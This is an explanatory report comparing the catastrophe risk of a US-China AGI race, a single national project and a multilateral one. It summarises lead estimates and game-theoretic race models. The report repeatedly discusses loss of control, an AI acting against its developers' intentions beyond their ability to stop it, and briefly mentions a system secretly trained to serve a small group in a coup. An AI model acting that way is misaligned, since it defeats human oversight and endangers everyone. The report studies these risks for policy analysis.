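# The Safety Risk of a Two-Nation AGI Race Compared with a Single National Project or a Multilateral One

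## The question and the three arrangements compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of that work. Companies in the United States and China are working towards both, and a central worry is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. This risk may depend on who builds the system and who is competing with them. A developer with a rival close behind has a reason to cut tests short, while one without a close rival has more time but fewer outsiders able to catch its mistakes. The question is whether catastrophe is least likely under a race between the United States and China, a project that one state runs alone, or a project or pace that several states agree on.

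Recent official usage has made one of these terms less clear. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reported that President Trump announced in September 2026 that American documents will call all AI "super intelligence". The White House said that the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to the term at a summit in Washington that month, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This usage includes even ordinary chatbots. The technical sense, which is the one that matters for loss of control, is far narrower.

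In a two-nation race, the United States and China each try to reach AGI first, through one developer or several. Trump summed up the logic of such a race when he said "whoever wins with AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026), though people dispute whether the two governments are racing to AGI. A single national project concentrates one state's AGI work in one developer. In a multilateral project, several states, including the main rivals, build AGI jointly or set its pace by agreement.

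People often confuse the number of competing states with the number of competing developers. Two states compete today, each with several developers, and merging all the American developers into one would still leave two states. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on this merger, concludes that it would probably reduce racing among Western companies but that its effect on racing with China is unclear, partly because China might respond by merging its own developers. "A single national project" can therefore mean either a lone builder with nobody close behind or a two-nation race with fewer developers. The argument that a single project could be careful without losing its lead works well for the lone builder, but a merger today would produce the two-nation race.

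### How an arrangement changes the risk

The arrangement most obviously affects risk by changing when dangerous systems arrive. A later date gives safety research longer to mature. Competition tends to bring the date forward, but a merger might too, since one project could pool all the computing power (compute) that rivals now split. However, Forethought points out that a country that speeds up now may gain a larger lead and use it to go slowly later, in the period between human-level AI and superintelligence, where the note places the start of the danger to human survival. An arrangement that reaches AGI a year sooner and then takes two years over that period could be safer than one that reaches AGI later and rushes to superintelligence.

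Competition also affects how much of their effort developers put into safety. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American developer Anthropic, argues that a neck-and-neck race would push companies on both sides to release models sooner with fewer precautions, and would make governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it is writing about and wants tighter export controls on them, so its argument that America needs a bigger lead also serves its own interest, but the mechanism is still plausible. Competition also has safety benefits that a merged project would lose. Forethought notes that competitors scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and may sell safer products where customers can tell the difference.

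Testing time is the time spent finding and fixing a model's dangers after it is trained and before it is used. Use inside the company counts, because a model that can escape control can do so from its developer's own computers. For example, Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected partners on 7 April 2026, but some version was available to staff from 24 February, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analysis by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026). Any tests in those six weeks came before the launch but after staff could start using a version of the model.

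The risk also depends on how many separate attempts could go wrong. If each of *n* attempts has an independent chance *p* of ending in loss of control, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5%, two attempts carry a risk of just under 10% and six carry about 26%. Real attempts are not independent, because developers copy one another's methods. Two systems built in the same way may share a flaw, in which case the second attempt adds less risk than the formula implies. Merging projects can also change *p*, since the merged project may be more or less careful.

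A lead is the time by which one developer or state is ahead of the next. Its effect on risk depends on whether the leader uses that time for tests or for getting further ahead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats the lead as the upper limit on pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. He argues that if American firms slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes him and describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer. If the answer is always "larger", the leader will never use the time for safety. Much of the argument over a single national project is about whether a state would use its lead for safety.

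The remaining risks are conflict between states and abuse of power. A state that expects to lose the race may try to steal its rival's models, sabotage its data centres or start a war. Forethought mentions a Chinese blockade of Taiwan as one possible response to a merger of American AI projects. Whoever controls the only advanced AI may also abuse it. With one project, fewer independent experts could notice that someone had secretly trained the system to serve a small group, which makes a coup easier.

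In the narrow sense, safety risk is the risk of loss of control. The date of arrival, the safety share, testing time, the number of attempts and the use of a lead all affect it directly. A wider definition also includes war and the abuse of power, which are catastrophes that people cause. Sabotage and theft can raise the narrow risk too. For example, someone who steals a model adds another attempt, probably with less testing. Which definition is used can still reverse the ranking of the arrangements. Forethought's tentative best guess is that a single Western project would be bad overall because it would concentrate power, but that it would do little to change the risk of AI takeover. On that analysis, someone who cares only about loss of control could be nearly indifferent to whether there is a single project.

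### The race at the end of 2026

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three American companies at the frontier against a changing group of dozens in China. The American companies usually named are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though Meta and SpaceXAI also have frontier models. Among the Chinese companies, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) names Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, and *China's AI runs on American chips* (80,000 Hours) adds Tencent and ByteDance. Most of the Chinese companies release their best models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. 80,000 Hours puts American compute at roughly 16 times China's.

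Most estimates of the American lead over China in AI count the months between the best Chinese model and the first American model that did equally well. Epoch AI, a research group, does this with an index that combines many tests into one scale. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025, so it is a better guide to the long-run gap than to the gap over the past year.

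The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI used a method from the statistics of school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to results from 35 models on 16 sets of tests. Each 200 points on the resulting scale triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek's model scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about twelve times the odds of solving any given task.

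DeepSeek's own results put the same model only about two months behind. CAISI got a different result mainly because it included tests that DeepSeek did not report, some of them unpublished. A developer can tune a model to well-known tests or report only those on which the model does well. CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, which is a good reason to prefer its estimate, even though CAISI belongs to one of the two competing countries.

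Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, narrowed the gap between the two countries and made the choice of index matter even more. scaling01 estimated that it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. More than half the weight of the Artificial Analysis index goes to agent work and short coding tasks, where Chinese developers are strongest. That index measures everyday usefulness better than general ability. Kimi K3 soon lost ground even there, falling from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times. Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

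For safety, the gap in dangerous abilities matters more than the average gap. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed frontier on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. These figures compare open models with closed ones, but the open models are Chinese and the closed frontier models are American.

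Some reports express the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound tiny. Caixin Global (2026) cites a figure of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily, a Chinese state outlet, gives about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). We can't convert a percentage of a test score into months without knowing how fast the score rises. In Epoch AI's data for December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, a difference of about 5%. OpenAI's o3 had already scored higher than the DeepSeek model, at 146.8, in April, seven and a half months before the DeepSeek model came out.

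In September 2026, President Trump put the American lead over China at a year to a year and a half. RT's *Trump dice cuánta ventaja le lleva EE.UU. a China* (2026) reported that he defended developing the technology without brakes that month, despite calls to slow down. Even the low end of his range is well above the recent measurements, and the high end exceeds the widest gap Epoch has recorded since 2023. His former AI adviser, David Sacks, had said "six to nine months", as quoted by 80,000 Hours.

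Some methods give a lead closer to the president's number. Public release dates understate the lead if American firms hold their best models back for longer than Chinese firms do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months for this, which brings the lead to about nine months. Other estimates look at how long China will need to match today's best American model. The trend line from scaling01 has Chinese models reaching the level of Mythos Preview 11 months after its launch, with a range of roughly nine to 14. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gave a range of six to 18 months for such a catch-up in PolitiFact's *Is the U.S. ‘leading China by a lot’ in AI?*. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models, for instance by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's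 answers. Because China can currently learn from them, the best estimate of the present lead looks like five to nine months.

With an 18-month lead, the United States could hold a model back for a year of tests and still be ahead. With a seven-month lead it could not, unless China also slowed down. ChinaTalk argues that China would slow down somewhat, because it would have fewer new American models to learn from.

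### Why rivals may hurry when neither wants to

Game theory is the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. Arguments about AI races often use one of its concepts, the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Self-interested players may get stuck at an equilibrium even if it is bad for them.

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players, each acting in its own interest, reach an outcome worse for both than if they had cooperated. Suppose the United States and China can each test their models fully or hurry, and each ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). In each pair of scores, the American score comes first.

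| | China tests fully | China hurries |
|---|---|---|
| The US tests fully | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| The US hurries | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China tests, the United States gets 3 by testing and 4 by hurrying. If China hurries, the United States gets 1 by testing and 2 by hurrying. The United States does better by hurrying in both cases, and the same holds for China, so both hurry and get 2, although each would get 3 if both tested. That is the only Nash equilibrium in the table. A bare promise to test doesn't change this outcome, since each side would gain by breaking it. Verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the other keeps an agreement, can help if cheating then brings a penalty large enough to make hurrying unattractive.

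This result depends entirely on the payoff of 4, which assumes that each country prefers winning by haste to a safe tie. If a hurried AGI might escape its builder's control, the winner risks disaster too, and the payoff should be lower. At 2.5, for example, testing becomes the best reply to a rival who tests. Both countries hurrying is still an equilibrium, but both testing is now one too, and which one they reach depends on whether each believes the other will test.

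## One-shot models: how the number of rivals changes the risk

One-shot models can show whether eight developers are more dangerous than two, which the prisoner's dilemma can't do because it has only two players and two choices. In a one-shot model, any number of players choose how careful to be, once and all at the same time. Their choices and some luck determine the outcome of the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this type for AI, and later researchers have extended it.

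### Capability, safety and enmity

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ. It chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so safety slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

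A team gains less from recklessness when μ is large, because the teams usually differ so much in capability that cutting corners rarely changes who wins. When μ is small, the teams are nearly equal in capability, so a slightly more reckless one can win.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so a team doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

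They start with teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. A developer may be in this position if it knows exactly what staff and computers it has but not how hard AGI is to build. All *n* teams are in the same position, so they all choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Its own win is worth *s* to it and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. The cut therefore gains it ε*se*/μ.
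- With probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. That costs it ε/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = μ/(*en*)

or complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*. The number of teams affects only the cost side. A team suffers from its own corner-cutting only if it wins, and the more rivals it has, the less often it wins. The gain from cutting a corner stays the same however many rivals there are.

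With μ at 1, the formula gives these risks:

| Number of teams | Risk at enmity 1 | Risk at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 75% |

Suppose that three of the eight teams are American and five are Chinese, and that enmity is 1. If the American teams merge, six teams remain and the risk is still 83%. If the Chinese teams also merge, the risk falls to 50%. Eliminating the remaining risk requires either merging the two national projects or halving the enmity between them. Mergers within each country therefore remove only part of the risk, and most of that reduction requires both countries to merge their teams.

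Nobody knows the real values of μ and *e*, so these percentages are illustrative. The model also gives every pair of teams the same enmity, as if OpenAI would mind losing to Anthropic as much as losing to a Chinese company. If American developers mind each other's success less than China's, merging them removes less danger than the table implies. The model draws a merged team's capability from the same range as any other team's, although a real merger would pool staff and compute.

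Enmity is probably easier to change than μ, which depends mostly on the technology. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. Sharing the winnings should also help, since a team that gets part of a rival's prize has less reason to fear that rival's success.

### What the teams know about each other

The results change if each team knows its own capability *x* but nobody else's, which Armstrong and colleagues call private information. Each team then chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with 1 as the maximum. Capable teams are careful because they expect to win anyway, and weak teams take the risks.

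With public information, every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and *e* is the enmity between teams. If enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake, the second team would have to set its own safety just below 0.3, for an expected payoff just below 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it gets half of 0.6, which is also 0.3, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader had chosen 0.7, the second team could have won with a safety level just below 0.4, for an expected payoff just below 0.4, which is more than the 0.35 it would get from losing.

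In the model, the leader takes more precautions the larger its lead, and none if it has no lead. This is the formal version of the argument for a large American lead. However, the leader in the model wants only to win and to avoid disaster, so it uses its whole lead to take precautions, which a real government might not do.

Knowledge can also make the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ at 2, the risk is 0% if no team knows any team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own (private information) and 42% if each knows every team's (public information). Under private information, a reckless team wins only if all the teams are weak. Under public information, even a strong leader takes fewer safety precautions when it sees a rival close behind. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a harm that comes from people learning something true. More knowledge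 doesn't always raise the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 1, two teams run a 56% risk under private information and 42% under public information.

Private information also produces the one case in which extra teams make the race safer. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 4, the risk is about 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two. Only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. But this reversal starts only when μ reaches about 3.8, where the risk is already down to about 5%, so it offers little reassurance about a dangerous race between close rivals. At μ = 1, the risk is 72% with five teams and 56% with two.

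All these results come from races that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied two states and let luck decide part of the outcome. If the two scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. A score that is higher by 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning at *m* = 5 and 73% at *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, the higher score always wins and the older model returns.

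More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether public information makes the race safer. With μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. States that can see each other's progress often find that they are far apart and compete less. Sometimes they find that they are close, and if the race is decisive, they drop most of their precautions.

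The United States and China fall between these two cases. Each can test the models the other has released but can only guess at what the other is keeping back. More openness about capabilities should therefore reduce the risk if a lead of a few months matters little, and increase it if the first AGI gives its builder a permanent lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures and success becomes more predictable, as they argue happened during the Manhattan Project. If they are right, this openness becomes riskier as a race progresses.

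Secrecy can be dangerous because a wrong belief about a rival can speed up a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of intercontinental missiles in the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the US Air Force privately expected it to have hundreds of missiles by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own, and in 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four missiles to its 40. The example is weaker evidence about safety, because it concerns how many missiles each side built, not how carefully it built them.

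In this model, if one state minds a disaster less than the other, it takes more risks, and the more careful state cuts its own safety in response. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may be the less careful side, by analogy with war, where democracies try harder to avoid casualties. They offer no evidence that the analogy holds for AI.

### When a losing team can also cause the disaster

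Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but a developer that is about to lose may already be training and using dangerous models. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore count both states' safety, with a weight of γ on the winner's level and 1 − γ on the loser's. For two states with full enmity (μ = 1), no information and a race that the higher score always wins, the risk is 50% if only the winner's safety counts and 75% if both count equally. With equal weights, each state still gives up speed for every precaution, but half of its safety when it wins depends on what its rival did.

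In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) goes further and lets any player trigger the catastrophe. Each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and the player more likely to win, but beyond a threshold that nobody knows, the technology destroys all the players. The overall risk therefore depends only on the most reckless player. Being more careful than that player lowers a player's chance of winning without reducing the risk, so in equilibrium everyone is equally reckless.

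Polborn finds that a race between two players is the worst case and that adding players makes everyone more careful, provided that no player values winning more than it fears the catastrophe. In Polborn's model, a player that goes past the threshold dies whether or not it would have won, so extra rivals don't reduce its fear of catastrophe. They do make recklessness less tempting, because a small edge is less likely to beat seven rivals than one. In the older model, an extra rival makes it less likely that a team's own AI will determine the outcome, so the team worries less about making that AI safe.

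The danger with two players can be large even if winning matters little to them. In Polborn's numerical example, both players value winning at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 42% if an edge of about 2% in power doubles a player's odds of winning, and about 7% if doubling the odds takes an edge of 26%. These figures are for the best equilibria, but complete recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium too.

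The two models therefore give different results for merging each country's developers into one. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, merging makes the race safer, while in Polborn's it could produce the most dangerous number of rivals. Polborn's model is more realistic in allowing a losing developer's AI to cause a catastrophe, but it also gives all the players the same threshold, so eight equally reckless developers are no more dangerous than one. If their systems could fail independently, each extra developer would add another chance of disaster, and this could outweigh the extra care. The effect of going from eight developers to two is therefore uncertain, but in both models going from two to one makes the race safer.

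### Resources, policy and the calendar

A year later, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied a different race and found that more firms do make it riskier. Their paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down. If the same total resources are split among more firms, more of those resources go into speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more dangerous when it does.

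They also find that firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI when there are fewer than a critical number of them, but above that number they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some AI executives warn of disaster and ask for regulation but keep building. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result and calls the conditions that produce such a race the "suicide region". It adds that checks on research slow the race during development but make it less stable close to the end.

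Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, it also makes AGI safer, because the firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. If there are more, it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on compute would therefore delay AGI in either case, but in a race between a few developers it could also leave them with less to spend on safety. This result doesn't carry over directly to American export controls, because they cut only China's resources, not every firm's.

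Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, binding commitments and a cautious public project can each help under some conditions. A public project that puts safety first could make its private rivals more careful. But the players in their model are firms under a government that can merge or regulate them. No government has that power over the United States and China, so these policies would need a treaty in a two-nation race.

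None of the models so far has a calendar, so they can't give the length of a delay or the time it leaves for tests. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds one. Each lab chooses, once, what share of its compute goes into capability research. The race runs from AI that can automate the engineering of machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up with time, so a slower lab usually reaches each level of capability with better protection. Gan assumes that three racing labs would take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe, figures he takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He then calculates what other arrangements would do:

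| Arrangement | Months | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 18 | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 | 6% |

The common rule sets the same research share for all three labs, at the level best for them jointly. Going from three labs to two adds almost ten months, and the common rule adds more than four years. The exact risks depend on the assumed 75%. If Gan starts from 25% instead, the common rule still lowers the risk, to about 4%, but there is much less risk to remove.

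Gan also tests partial measures. If only one of the three labs slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals slow only a little and the risk falls to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitments by single firms, but going by Gan's figures, these achieve only about a quarter of what a rule for everyone would. If all three labs are required to raise the safety share of their compute from 5% to 25%, they respond by moving even more compute into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54%.

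If every lab published its capability findings immediately, though, none of Gan's labs could get ahead, so they would all slow to the pace of the common rule even without the rule. This is compatible with the finding that information raises risk, because that finding concerns information about rivals' progress. A leader who learns that a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry, but when labs share all their methods, there is no lead to compete for. In practice, labs publish their findings late and keep some of them private. Gan also leaves foreign rivals out of the model. For the United States and China to slow down in this way, both would have to publish.

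Gan holds each lab's compute fixed when the number of labs changes, so his two-lab race shows what happens when a competitor leaves, rather than when two labs merge and pool their compute. A merged lab could move faster than his figures show. His labs also make one choice for the whole race, whereas the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe (2026)* can change speed during the race, and slowing down together can then be an equilibrium.

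### Accidents, the cost of safety and the careful lone team

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the first AI either works or causes a disaster, so nobody can learn from a smaller accident. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), firms can learn from each other's experience. Competition may lead a firm to deploy too early to gain the advantage of being first, or to hold back and let a rival find the problems. Racing is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. The United States and China might likewise slow down if one of them had a serious but survivable accident. The one-shot models leave out this possibility and so somewhat overstate the risk, but learning from accidents won't help if nobody can stop the first serious failure.

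In these models, every precaution also slows a team down. Some real precautions may do so less, for instance because customers prefer a reliable product. In the formula for teams without information, if a unit of safety lowers a team's score by only half a unit, the equilibrium level of safety doubles, just as it does when enmity halves. In the example with two teams, full enmity and μ at 1, the risk then falls from 50% to 0%. Precautions that slowed teams less could therefore lower the risk as much as a merger, without any agreement between the rivals.

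For a single project, the most important assumption is that a lone team is perfectly careful. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a lone team a risk of 0% because it gains nothing by cutting safety and can always choose complete safety. Real teams can be impatient. In Gan's model, labs slightly prefer earlier payoffs and accept a 6% risk even under the common rule. Bostrom, who co-developed the original model, later argued in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that even high chances of catastrophe are often worth accepting for the sake of people now alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. A government that agreed with him might take large risks even without a rival.

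Even a lone team may not know how to make its AI safe. Suppose the best precautions leave a 20% chance of disaster. In the two-team example, each team still chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the total risk is 60%. A merger would cut it to 20%, but any further reduction would have to come from better safety research.

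## Models over time: when two rivals would slow down

A one-shot model can show how careful players will be if they want to win, but researchers disagree about whether winning would be worthwhile. A state that prefers a safe tie to a rushed win is not in a prisoner's dilemma, and it will slow down if it trusts its rival to do the same.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think the race is unavoidable usually see it as a prisoner's dilemma. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, they would like to stop but think somebody worse would then build AGI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this as a formula in which each state's security is its own capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ is a positive number. A state that pauses alone loses security, so both states cut safety work to the minimum. But the formula has no term for a disaster,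 because the paper treats defeat by a rival as an immediate risk and misalignment as a future one. A state that ignores the danger will race, so we can learn little from the result about a state that takes it seriously.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the usual reason for racing, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, but argue that this also makes trying to win dangerous. If superintelligence can overcome a nuclear deterrent, China and Russia have a reason to attack an American project before it succeeds. Losing control of a system that can defeat any army would also be worse than losing control of any other. The system would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is when methods of control are most likely to fail. Even if the winner keeps control, the few people who command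 the system could overthrow their own country's institutions.

They therefore treat the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side likes mutual restraint best but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. These are their payoffs, with the American score first:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| The US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both equilibria. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing, so it should hold back if *p* is at least 1/9, or about 11%.

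That is very little trust, and another example in the same paper requires far more. In that example, the United States gives itself a 90% chance of controlling its superintelligence. It thinks China is 20% likely to build one if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. Racing therefore has a 10% risk of the worst outcome, compared with 20% for holding back, so the United States races. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

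The two examples differ so much because winning is far more dangerous in one than in the other. In the table, a state that races alone gets only a fifth of what mutual restraint would give it, while in the other example it has a 90% chance of a good outcome. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect, but this is true only if winning is about as dangerous as their table assumes. Their argument also applies only to governments that expect a decisive military advantage. A government that expects AGI to make it rich without disarming anyone has less reason to fear an attack and may still want to win.

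Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, begin with a prisoner's dilemma and revise the payoffs twice:

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With the dangers of a race included | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With doubts about the winner's dominance as well | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The added dangers include misuse, nuclear instability and less time for safety research. They lower each state's payoff from a mutual race from 2 to 1, but racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back too. If the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Making a mutual race more frightening therefore doesn't end the prisoner's dilemma, and the payoff for racing alone has to fall.

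Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. Rivals could steal its model or sabotage its data centres, and a rival only slightly behind may be able to defend itself. In their view, racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But it is still as good as restraint if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival would race. In a trust dilemma, the payoff for racing alone must be below 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't consider that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, which could lower the payoff that far.

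They take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a state that starts racing makes its rival more likely to do the same.

### How bad a disaster has to be

The payoff to a country that races while its rival holds back depends on how likely its victory is to end in disaster and how much worse disaster is than defeat. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that restraint can become stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise found that counting cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation.

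Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how large the cost must be. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *W*, and a disaster costs both states *C*. The winner's system has a 15% chance of causing a disaster if the winner raced (a safety level *s* of 0.85) and no chance if it paused. One state always wins, so a "pause" is really a slower and perfectly safe race, which is a generous assumption.

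Let *q* be a state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice, and let racing multiply a state's odds of winning by e^*B*. Pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))*q* / (1 − *s*) − 1

and the best reply to a rival that races if

*C* ≥ *sW*(e^*B* − 1)*q* / (1 − *s*) − 1.

For two equally matched states, *q* is 0.5, and the formulas give these thresholds for *C*:

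| Effect of racing on the odds of winning | What the loser gets | A mutual pause is an equilibrium above | A mutual race is an equilibrium below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 4.5 | Nothing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Multiplied by 2.1 | Nothing | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Multiplied by 4.5 | 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, the states are in a trust dilemma. When the loser gets nothing, a *C* of 0 means that a disaster is exactly as bad as defeat. States that take this view race in every case in the table. In the first row, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma only if the states think the drop from defeat to disaster is at least 1.6 times as large as the drop from victory to defeat. That is a judgement about values as much as about technology.

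A higher risk can have the same effect. Less careful racers are also faster in this model, but if racing carried a 50% risk of disaster instead of 15%, the first row's threshold for a mutual pause would still fall to about zero. States that considered defeat as bad as disaster would then accept a mutual pause, but they would still race if they expected their rival to race.

A lead makes the laggard harder to persuade to pause. Suppose the leader would win 73% of the time if both made the same choice, with the other assumptions as in the first row. The leader then accepts a mutual pause once *C* reaches 0.4, but the laggard accepts one only once *C* reaches 2.8. With a larger lead, the leader pauses at some values of *C* where the laggard still races. If the model is right about this, China would need more convincing than the United States because it is behind.

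Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing polls, open letters and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. These are weak evidence of how the two rival governments perceive that cost. In September 2026, President Trump was still defending unrestrained AI development. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

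A more basic objection is that all these games treat a state as one player. Katzke and Futerman count the overthrow of a country's institutions as a drawback of winning, and for most citizens it would be. But the leader who ended up in command of the superintelligence might see it as a benefit. Leaders could then be in a prisoner's dilemma while their citizens were in a trust dilemma. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a party facing an election every four years may make choices that go against the country's long-term interest. Leaders would still want to avoid a disaster, since it would kill them too, but the danger would have to be larger or more obvious before they preferred restraint.

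### Two rivals who can change speed

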